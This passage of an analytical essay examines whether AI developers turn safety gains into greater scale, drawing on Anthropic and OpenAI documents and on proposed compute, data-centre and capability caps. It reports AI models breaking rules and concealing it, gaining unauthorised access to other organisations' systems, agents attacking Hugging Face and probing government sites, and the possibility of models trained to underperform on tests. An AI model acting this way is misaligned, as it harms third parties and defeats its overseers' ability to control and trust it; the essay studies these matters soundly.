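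This result seems opposite to Trammell's because the two models describe different kinds of safety work. In Trammell's formula, safety work makes every scale somewhat less dangerous, but any scale above zero still carries some risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it extends a completely safe zone. The technique that worked only up to a scale of 2 had a milder form of this effect. The paced firms still turn every advance in safety into capability, like a developer under a risk ceiling, but their ceiling is zero and they keep to it voluntarily.

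Voluntary pacing depends on each firm being able to see what the other is doing. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can race secretly and build a lead before its rival notices. In that case, when the danger is moderate, firms keep pacing only if the delay before deployment is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result for firms that can stop developing altogether. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first.

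People don't always respond to danger as they do in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster and paid more. In every version of the game, they often chose it, even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%. The participants were not running AI companies and faced no real disaster, so the experiment is weak evidence about how companies behave. But it suggests that competitors may not slow down even when the risk to themselves is high.

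## Whether AI developers spend safety gains on scale

It is hard to tell from company reports whether real developers behave like the one in Trammell's model, partly because "safer" usually describes only one part of the expected harm. The whole is a product of three factors:

**expected harm = failures per use × number of uses × harm per failure**

Safety tests mostly try to measure how often a system fails per use. A use might be one conversation, or one task given to an AI agent, a system that works through many steps on its own. Total harm also depends on the number of uses and the damage each failure does, and scale affects both. A widely used system has more chances to fail, and a capable system with a lot of freedom can do more damage when it fails.

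Suppose people use a system a million times a year and it fails 100 times, doing one unit of harm each time. Its developer then halves the failure rate.

| | Failures per million uses | Uses (millions) | Harm per failure | Expected harm | Share of expected gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | |
| Safer, with no other change | 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0% |
| Use rises 1.8 times | 50 | 1.8 | 1 | 90 | 80% |
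| Harm per failure also rises 1.5 times | 50 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 135 | 170% |

In the last row, expected harm ends 35% higher than it began, although the system fails half as often. Neither increase alone would have cancelled the gain, but together they multiply harm by 2.7, and any factor above 2 outweighs a halved failure rate. This is backfire if the lower failure rate caused both increases.

### Claude Mythos Preview

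A real case of the same pattern comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, Anthropic calls the model the best-aligned it has released by nearly every available measure. Alignment here means how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic nevertheless thinks the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it has released.

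Anthropic illustrates this with mountaineering guides. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder, more dangerous climbs, and the added danger can outweigh the guide's caution.

The comparison also shows why an average failure rate can mislead. Suppose a system used to fail on one easy task in 10,000 and one hard task in 1,000, and people gave it only easy ones. A million uses produced 100 failures. A new version fails half as often on both kinds, so people trust it with hard tasks a tenth of the time. In another million uses, it fails 45 times on easy tasks and 50 times on hard ones. The total of 95 is almost as high as before, even though tests on either kind of task would show that the failure rate had halved.

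Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rates the model's alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Two months earlier, Anthropic had rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, its previous leading model, as "very low but not negligible". The April rating covers only the danger that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic estimates this risk from how likely the model is to attempt such tampering and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

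The April documents contain some evidence about each of the three factors:

- **Failures per use** seem to have fallen. In early versions of the model, Anthropic found rare cases of rule-breaking followed by concealment, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. It found no clear cases in the final version.
- **Use** grew, at least inside the company. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, producing data and other work, and gave it more autonomy than any earlier model.
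- **Harm per failure** probably rose. On a test of finding known weaknesses in real software, the model scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic says that such skills make the model better at working around restrictions.

The ratings are verbal judgements, so nobody can calculate a rebound from them. They also come from the company that built the model and profits from it. The first factor depends on the tests. Caroline Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in November that "safer than its predecessor" means a model scored better on evaluations somebody built.

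Anthropic made the same mistake with Mythos Preview as the developer Trammell describes, who overestimates safety. Its automated tests were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the worst incidents occurred. The company says it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let its staff use them.

In one sentence of the system card, Anthropic comes close to describing risk compensation. It writes that it saw "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" and "accordingly" came to use the model quite broadly, often with more access and less frequent human involvement. But the sentence combines alignment with reliability, and people would use a more reliable tool more often even if it were no safer. Davis's study of clothes washers had the same problem.

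Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, and offered it to a small number of partners for defending software against attack. Anthropic says its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. It did so mainly because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, which would have been dangerous in the wrong hands even if the model always did what its user wanted. For the first time, Anthropic also reviewed a model's alignment for 24 hours before wide internal use.

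### Safeguards that permit a wider release

By September Anthropic had found a way to offer a model of this class to the public. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the public form, has extra safeguards that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it.

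This looks like a developer using a safety gain to increase scale. In April, Anthropic said it was still developing the safeguards needed for a general release. Once it had suitable ones, it released models of this kind widely, so it is reasonable to think the safeguards led to the release.

The wider release may not have offset much of the safety gain. When the safeguards flag a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. If that is right, the wider release mostly added uses in which a failure does little harm, and the number of uses could grow enormously without restoring much of the danger. Anthropic concedes that bypassing the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

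These safeguards work against people who misuse the model, but they do little to reduce the risk that the model itself misbehaves while Anthropic's staff use it, which is the risk the company's alignment ratings describe.

### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and the September system card gives the same rating. Anthropic said it had become less certain after disclosing incidents in its cybersecurity tests, although it still thought its arguments probably supported a lower rating. It did not attribute the change to a rebound, in which risk would rise again as models grew more capable.

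Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests built by the same outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake. The models ran without the public versions' safeguards, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe.

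One of the four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. The company therefore did not know about it when it gave its "very low" ratings in February and April. Part of what changed after those ratings was what Anthropic knew, and its discovery of this earlier incident is not evidence that safety gains created a new danger.

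Outside reviewers have broadly accepted the new rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk is low.

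METR had much more access when it reviewed another section of the same report, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July.

A company that responded strongly to danger would slow down when it raised its own estimate of the risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly and that its staff were making heavy use of a new internal model, which the company did not plan to release. Anthropic did suspend some evaluations and its riskier training environments after the incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety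 Research* (2026), which cites a stock-market filing of 26 October. In the filing, the company also says that its models write a growing share of its code and that its monitoring doesn't cover every use.

Mythos 5.1 is another reason to doubt a tight link between safety and scale. On Anthropic's automated tests, it behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5, the company's previous leading model, while scoring slightly higher on capability, though the capability difference is within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 did behave better than some other recent models. Still, Anthropic went ahead with it even though, by this measure, it was no better aligned than the last model.

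### What would show that safety caused the growth

The invented example assumed that a lower failure rate caused use to rise 1.8 times. Use of AI may have been growing anyway, and the faster it was growing, the smaller the rebound. The table also keeps harm per failure at one unit.

| Growth in use without the safety gain | Expected harm without the safety gain | Expected harm if the gain didn't affect use | Actual expected harm | Rebound |
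|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 90 | 80% |
| 1.5 times | 150 | 75 | 90 | 20% |
| 1.8 times | 180 | 90 | 90 | 0% |

As with emissions, the total is the same in every row, so an observer can't infer the rebound from it. The same is true when harm rises by 35%. If use and harm per failure would have grown just as much without the safety gain, expected harm would have reached 270 instead of 135. The rebound would then be zero, even though harm is higher than at the start.

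AI companies have many other reasons to grow. Anthropic attributes the unusually large jump in Mythos Preview's capabilities to specific advances by its human researchers. Mowshowitz repeats a critic's list of Anthropic's recent moves, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. A company that has ordered that much computing power will expect to use it, and competition and customer demand also encourage it to grow.

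To isolate the effect of safety, researchers could compare models that are equally capable but not equally safe. The early and final versions of Mythos Preview come fairly close, because Anthropic applied some of its most effective safety training only after the early versions. If staff gave the final version more access and checked its work less, its greater safety would be a likely cause. A company could also randomly assign teams one of two equally capable versions with different failure rates, tell each team the rate, and record how closely people supervised the model.

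Comparing companies would be harder. Only a handful train the most capable models, they copy one another's safety techniques, and they release new models every few months, so there would be few clean cases to compare.

Companies' stated reasons for their decisions are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they are easier to get. If a company announces that it will not release or train a model without a certain safeguard, and goes ahead once it has the safeguard, then the safeguard probably changed its decision. OpenAI made a public commitment of roughly this kind in September 2026.

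### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, in a public version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

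Later that month OpenAI again paused work, this time most training and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when confident that additional safeguards were in place, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

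These decisions are consistent with the rebound account, even though OpenAI gave up scale for safety, because the company was responding to bad news about safety and rebound is a response to good news. In Trammell's model, a developer that cuts its scale when AI looks more dangerous will increase it again when AI looks safer. OpenAI's pauses also weaken the objection from the reader of Trammell's post who saw no meaningful restraint among developers.

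Whether it counts as a rebound when a company resumes after adding safeguards depends on what the company would have done without them. Suppose a developer operates at a scale of 100, and an incident reveals that each unit of scale carries 3 units of expected harm, for a total of 300. The developer cuts its scale to 20, which lowers expected harm to 60. Engineers then add safeguards that reduce expected harm per unit to 1, and the developer returns to a scale of 100, with a total expected harm of 100.

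If the developer would otherwise have stayed at 20 indefinitely, the safeguards should have reduced expected harm from 60 to 20. It rose to 100 instead, which is a rebound of 200%. If commercial pressure would soon have brought the developer back to 100 anyway, the safeguards reduced expected harm from 300 to 100, and there was no rebound.

The second description seems closer to the truth for OpenAI's summer pause. The pause lasted only two weeks, and a company with strong rivals would find it hard to stop for much longer. Anthropic has dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it cannot show the risks are under control, which suggests that companies don't expect to hold out alone. This makes safeguards more valuable and voluntary restraint less valuable. The September pause had an explicit condition and no announced end date, so the safeguards may matter more to that decision.

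The evidence of rebound would be clearer if a company used new safeguards to go beyond its earlier plans, for example by giving its agents more access than they had before the pause. Returning to an existing plan with better protection is ordinary good practice. The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is harder to classify. If OpenAI eventually makes it safe enough to release, the safety work will have caused the release, and total risk could rise or fall depending on how safe the model is and what it replaces.

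### The argument that safety postpones failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety work can be harmful even if developers don't respond to it. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so if she got it, she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

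They apply the same reasoning to AI, with four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. For AI, they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

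It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

AI here grows at the same rate however safe it is, unlike in a rebound, and safety only delays the first failure until AI has grown further. Cappelen and colleagues mention something like a rebound in passing. If AI seems safe, it may attract more funding, which would speed up progress and make the catastrophe happen sooner.

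Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because on this argument a rarer disaster comes later and is worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep ahead for three reasons. First, every safety measure relies at some point on fallible people and equipment. Second, control gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage needs no precision. Third, if AI helps to keep people safe, its capacity to protect and its capacity to harm will fluctuate, so a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

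**Mitigators** accept that a failure will come but want to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this sort, but object that many forms of mitigation also affect when failures happen. Even if the average date stays the same, a wider spread of dates means that some failures come much later, and the extra harm from those could outweigh the benefit of others coming earlier. They concede that some measures avoid this problem. For example, handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. A reliable way to shut down an AI agent immediately might likewise make failures less likely and limit their damage.

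Holists say it is a mistake to focus on the first failure, because people might learn from it, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe. They also imagine a terrorist who is going to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when the reader can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town is now the first target, yet saving it is plainly right. Cappelen and colleagues answer that learning is slow and that the benefits are speculative. They agree that the village example raises complications if catastrophe is coming regardless, but they think nobody can be sure that it is.

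That last answer is sensible, but it exposes the weakest part of their own argument, the assumption that a failure is certain. This is not an outright contradiction, because 10,000 deaths is far short of the end of humanity. But the difficulty of perfect safety is not enough support for a premise on which the conclusion depends so heavily.

Suppose AI passes through ten levels of power and then stops becoming more dangerous. The chance of failure is the same at each level, and a failure at level 7 does 7 units of harm. After the first failure, AI advances no further.

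| Chance of failure at each level | Chance of any failure | Average harm if one happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 89% | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 65% | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 40% | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 5.4 | 0.5 |

As AI gets safer, a failure does more harm on average if it happens, as Cappelen and colleagues say. When failure is nearly certain to begin with, safety work therefore raises expected harm at first, from 2.0 to 3.4. Further safety work lowers expected harm again, because the chance of no failure at all grows.

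If the levels went on forever with the same chance of failure at each, failure would eventually be certain. Cutting that chance from 10% to 5% would then double expected harm from 10 to 20 units, and the argument would succeed. But if the chance started at 10% and halved at every level, the total chance of failure would be only about 19%, however many levels there were. The first premise therefore amounts to a prediction that the risk at each new level won't shrink fast enough. Fallible people and equipment are a good reason to worry about this, but they don't make it certain.

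The climbing analogy has another weakness, close to the holists' objection. A climber who breaks her leg at four feet stops climbing. Cappelen and colleagues reply to holists that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every later climb too. They assume that each climb starts from the ground, but AI developers keep their models, computers and research after an accident. OpenAI restarted its largest training run about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, an incident far milder than a failure in the philosophers' sense. If developers resume from roughly where they were before an accident, withholding safety measures may add an early disaster without preventing the later one.

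## What a cap on AI could count

The American sulphur cap worked because every large power plant had a meter in its smokestack, so each ton emitted could be traced to one operator. A cap on AI also needs a quantity that somebody can measure and attribute to a particular company. A regulator would most like to limit the probability of catastrophe, which no instrument can measure. Chips and megawatts are easy to count but only loosely connected with danger.

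### Computing power per training run

To train a large model, a developer runs thousands of chips for weeks or months. The size of the run is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, and there are two ways to calculate it. One starts from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that, so 10,000 H100s perform 10^25 operations in about a month. The other starts from the model:

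**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens also takes about 10^25 operations. An inspector who sees both sets of records can check one against the other. The developer knows the figure before training starts, so a regulator can refuse a run in advance.

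The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses this measure. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The compute limit is therefore temporary, and the bill's permanent limit is a ban on superintelligence, which it defines by capability.

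The threshold is low for 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and by mid-2025 it had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. The pause would stop the leading companies from developing their main models, rather than hold those models at their present size.

Larger training runs generally produce more capable models, but a count of training operations doesn't capture other important sources of capability. A model often gives better answers if it works on each question for longer, which adds nothing to its training total. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability with far fewer operations.

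Companies could also stay under the limit by dividing the training. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and sells it to another, which trains it with 6 × 10^24 more. Neither company has reached the limit, but training the finished model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The law would have to count every operation that went into the model, whoever performed it.

An opinion piece against the bill, Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), predicts that companies would spread their training across many smaller sites. Some already do. Microsoft links data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta to train one model, and Prime Intellect has trained a model across five countries. Spreading out a run doesn't reduce the number of operations, so an illegal run would still be illegal, but it would be harder to detect, especially if each cloud provider saw only its own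 share.

Another objection in the article is that lawmakers can't agree on the number. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, while California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, as the cap of 8.95 million tons of sulphur dioxide was. But 10^25 operations produce a better model every year, while a ton of sulphur dioxide does the same damage regardless of when a plant emits it.

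### How better algorithms loosen a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. They measure the gain as effective compute, the number of operations an older method would have needed for the same result. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers who all obey a limit of 10^25 operations could still use three times as much effective compute after one year, nine times after two and 27 times after three.

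The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. It estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

| Time for the required computation to halve | Improvement per year | Effective compute under a fixed limit after three years | Limit that would hold effective compute at 10^25 |
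|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times as much | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times as much | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 27 times as much | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times as much | 6.8 × 10^22 |

A 2025 follow-up, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compares models by their scores on many tests and finds rates that are higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that much of the measured gain came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and that this switch helps large runs much more than small ones. Progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed, so a limit low enough to keep every run small might loosen more slowly than the table suggests.

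The superintelligence bill addresses this problem by requiring the new department's secretary to adjust the threshold every year. With threefold progress a year, the secretary would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10^23 operations within three years to keep effective compute constant. That is slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and 100 H100s could perform that many operations in under four months. The department would need to watch a few dozen companies at most in the first year, but anyone who could rent 100 chips by the third.

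Live Trading News takes the yearly adjustment as proof that the threshold doesn't measure risk. The threshold is only a rough proxy for risk, but it can still be useful while a regulator keeps it up to date. Each adjustment also makes the limit harder to enforce, which is a more serious problem.

A comparison with coal shows why a limit on the input fails for AI. A tonne of typical hard coal gives off roughly 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, however good the boiler. If a government caps coal at 100 tonnes, a better boiler gets more electricity from it, but emissions from coal stay at about 240 tonnes. But power stations can get around the cap by burning gas. A cap on carbon covers both fuels and credits stations that capture their emissions.

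With AI, the danger comes from what the computation produces. Limiting computing power is like capping coal to limit electricity, and the cap weakens whenever boilers become more efficient. Developers can also gain capability in ways a compute cap doesn't count, such as longer reasoning after training, just as utilities can generate electricity without coal.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes who benefits from AI's equivalent of better boilers, which includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone can get a better model for the same money, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first.

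Suppose an hour on an H100 costs $2. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million hours and costs $14 million. If algorithms improve threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, training a model of the same ability costs about $190,000 after three years. A small company could then train one, but without a cap the leading companies would already have much more capable models.

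Under a fixed limit per run, the leaders could still use better algorithms but could no longer outspend everyone else, so smaller developers would catch up with them at the limit. Pilz and colleagues consider it important that large developers find dangerous capabilities first, because they can test for them and warn others before the capabilities spread. A cap would delay dangerous capabilities by slowing the leaders, but it would also leave less time for warning between the first dangerous model and the point when such models became common.

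### Total computing power and the November export rule

A cap on total computing power would cover training, research experiments and everyday use, so a company couldn't avoid it by dividing one training run into several. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and a government could register each chip at the factory and track it to its owner. But a company could still concentrate its computing power on a single model. With 10^27 operations a year, it could train 100 models at the bill's threshold or one model with 100 times as much computation.

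The American rules that come closest to such a cap restrict what particular countries can obtain. A January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register requires, among other conditions, that a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. This limit grows with American sales, much as an intensity standard lets emissions grow with output. If American shipments double from one million chips to two million, the limit rises from 500,000 to one million.

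In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule on rented computing power (BIS, 2026). Its stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around the existing chip restrictions by renting from data centres in third countries. The bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

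The rule counts "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million points, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that share work count together. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists five further countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where most shipments of advanced chips now need a licence.

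The newsletter ChinaTalk puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of full speed, those chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations.

The rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and that a data centre's refusal to answer questions counts as a warning sign. Providers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

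None of this caps the world's computing power. BIS can license any amount, and ChinaTalk notes that BIS will decide case by case, with no stated criteria. A Malaysian data centre that turns away a Chinese customer can rent the same chips to somebody else. A Chinese company can also rent chips in Virginia, because the rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States.

The rule exempts computing that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video or advertisement to show. But the same chip can rank videos or train a language model, and a count of operations doesn't show which it did. ChinaTalk reports that the company running the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Much of the rule's effect could therefore depend on how BIS interprets the exemption.

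ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and about a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. In April it had estimated the overall share at more than a third. In its model, each 10% of that rented power that the rule blocks delays China's growth in advanced computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so blocking half would delay it by five or six months. That delay matters to two countries in a race, but it would do little to limit the total danger if the leading country kept adding computing power.

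### Data-centre capacity

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need building permits and grid connections and show up in satellite pictures. Epoch AI tracks overseas sites that seem to have Chinese tenants, and by ChinaTalk's count, three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the computing power at those sites.

A second bill from Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), was introduced in March and would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres throughout the United States. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.

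An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 20 megawatts can run about 14,000 of them, enough to perform 10^25 operations in three weeks. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress instead defined a covered data centre by computing capacity, with a threshold of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s.

Megawatts are a worse measure than operations because they don't reflect improvements in chips as well as in algorithms. If each year chips perform 1.4 times as many operations per watt and algorithms become three times as efficient, a fixed power supply supports 74 times as much effective compute after three years. The bill limits this by banning upgrades. But it doesn't define an upgrade, and if replacing a worn-out server with a newer model counts as maintenance, the computing power of existing sites can keep growing.

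The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, and would publish quarterly reports on each site's energy, water, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or what companies use them for, the two facts that matter most for judging AI risk.

The bill has many purposes besides preventing catastrophe. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, shared the gains from AI with workers, kept data centres from raising electricity bills, gave communities a veto and guaranteed union jobs. The halt could therefore continue for years after Congress was satisfied about safety, or end with systems no safer if the approval process was weak.

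To limit leakage, the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. It would also prevent a rush to build, because construction already under way would have to stop. State-level pauses are easier to anticipate, and a limit that companies anticipate can increase building before it takes effect. Live Trading News quotes a Goldman Sachs strategist who thinks some companies may bring spending forward into 2027 to start projects before new rules apply.

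### Measured capability

The superintelligence bill's permanent ban is meant to limit what a system can do. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, the ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

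Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and resist being shut down. If breaking into a secured system were enough, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July would already be illegal. Developers could build much more capable systems before the ban applied if a system had to meet every criterion.

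Developers, outside evaluators and government institutes can run tests of capability. Passing a test is strong evidence that a model has the capability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the same model might succeed with better instructions, more tools or another day to work on the problem. A developer that needs a low score to release its product also has less reason to look for ways to raise the score, and could train the model to do badly on tests it recognises.

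A capability limit also takes effect late. A regulator can refuse a training run because of its size before it starts, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and someone could steal or misuse it before the results are in. Tests during training would help if capabilities grew gradually enough for the developer to stop in time.

A regulator also cannot divide a capability limit into permits. The limit applies to each system separately, like a speed limit, so it does not restrict how many systems run just below it.

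### Extent of deployment

AI companies bill for the use of their systems, so they have records of how many people use them and how many requests those people send. These records are as good as most emissions data, as long as the company runs the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately, and nobody can count the uses.

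It is also hard to choose a unit. A limit of a million requests a day would allow a million short answers about cooking, or a million agents that each work all night on a company's network. Customers would respond by asking for more in each request. A limit on tokens would prevent that, but it would still count a recipe the same as a cyberattack of equal length. Safeguards like those on Claude Fable 5.1 further weaken the link between how much a model is used and how dangerous that use is.

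A deployment cap also has to cover the AI a company runs internally. A cap on sales or public users would have missed both the attack on Hugging Face and the heavy use of Mythos Preview by Anthropic's own staff. A regulator could instead limit how many agents may run at once with access to the internet or to important computer systems. That would track the danger more closely, but inspectors would need to see how each company sets its agents' permissions.

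### Computing power as a trigger for safeguards

Most laws and bills that mention computing power use it to decide who must take precautions, without limiting how much anybody may use. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an unofficial summary, describes a Senate bill that would require federal testing of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that refused to submit a system would pay at least $1 million a day.

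A badly chosen threshold does less damage in a law that requires testing than in a ban. If the threshold is too low, the testing law puts some harmless models through an unnecessary test, while the ban stops people from building them. Better algorithms weaken both kinds of threshold equally, because they eventually let a developer build a dangerous model below either one.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in June 2026, is a fuller example of a safeguard requirement. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. A company that met these requirements could still train a model ten times as large and sell it to ten times as many customers.

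The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This resembles a risk ceiling with no numerical value, and the Secretary would have to recognise the danger in time to act. The incident reports and audits would provide some of the evidence.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. That bill may have better prospects than either of Sanders's. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump, who opposes broad federal controls. According to Live Trading News, the superintelligence bill has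 not had a hearing or a vote. Like all bills that Congress has not passed, it lapses in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Ceilings on estimated risk

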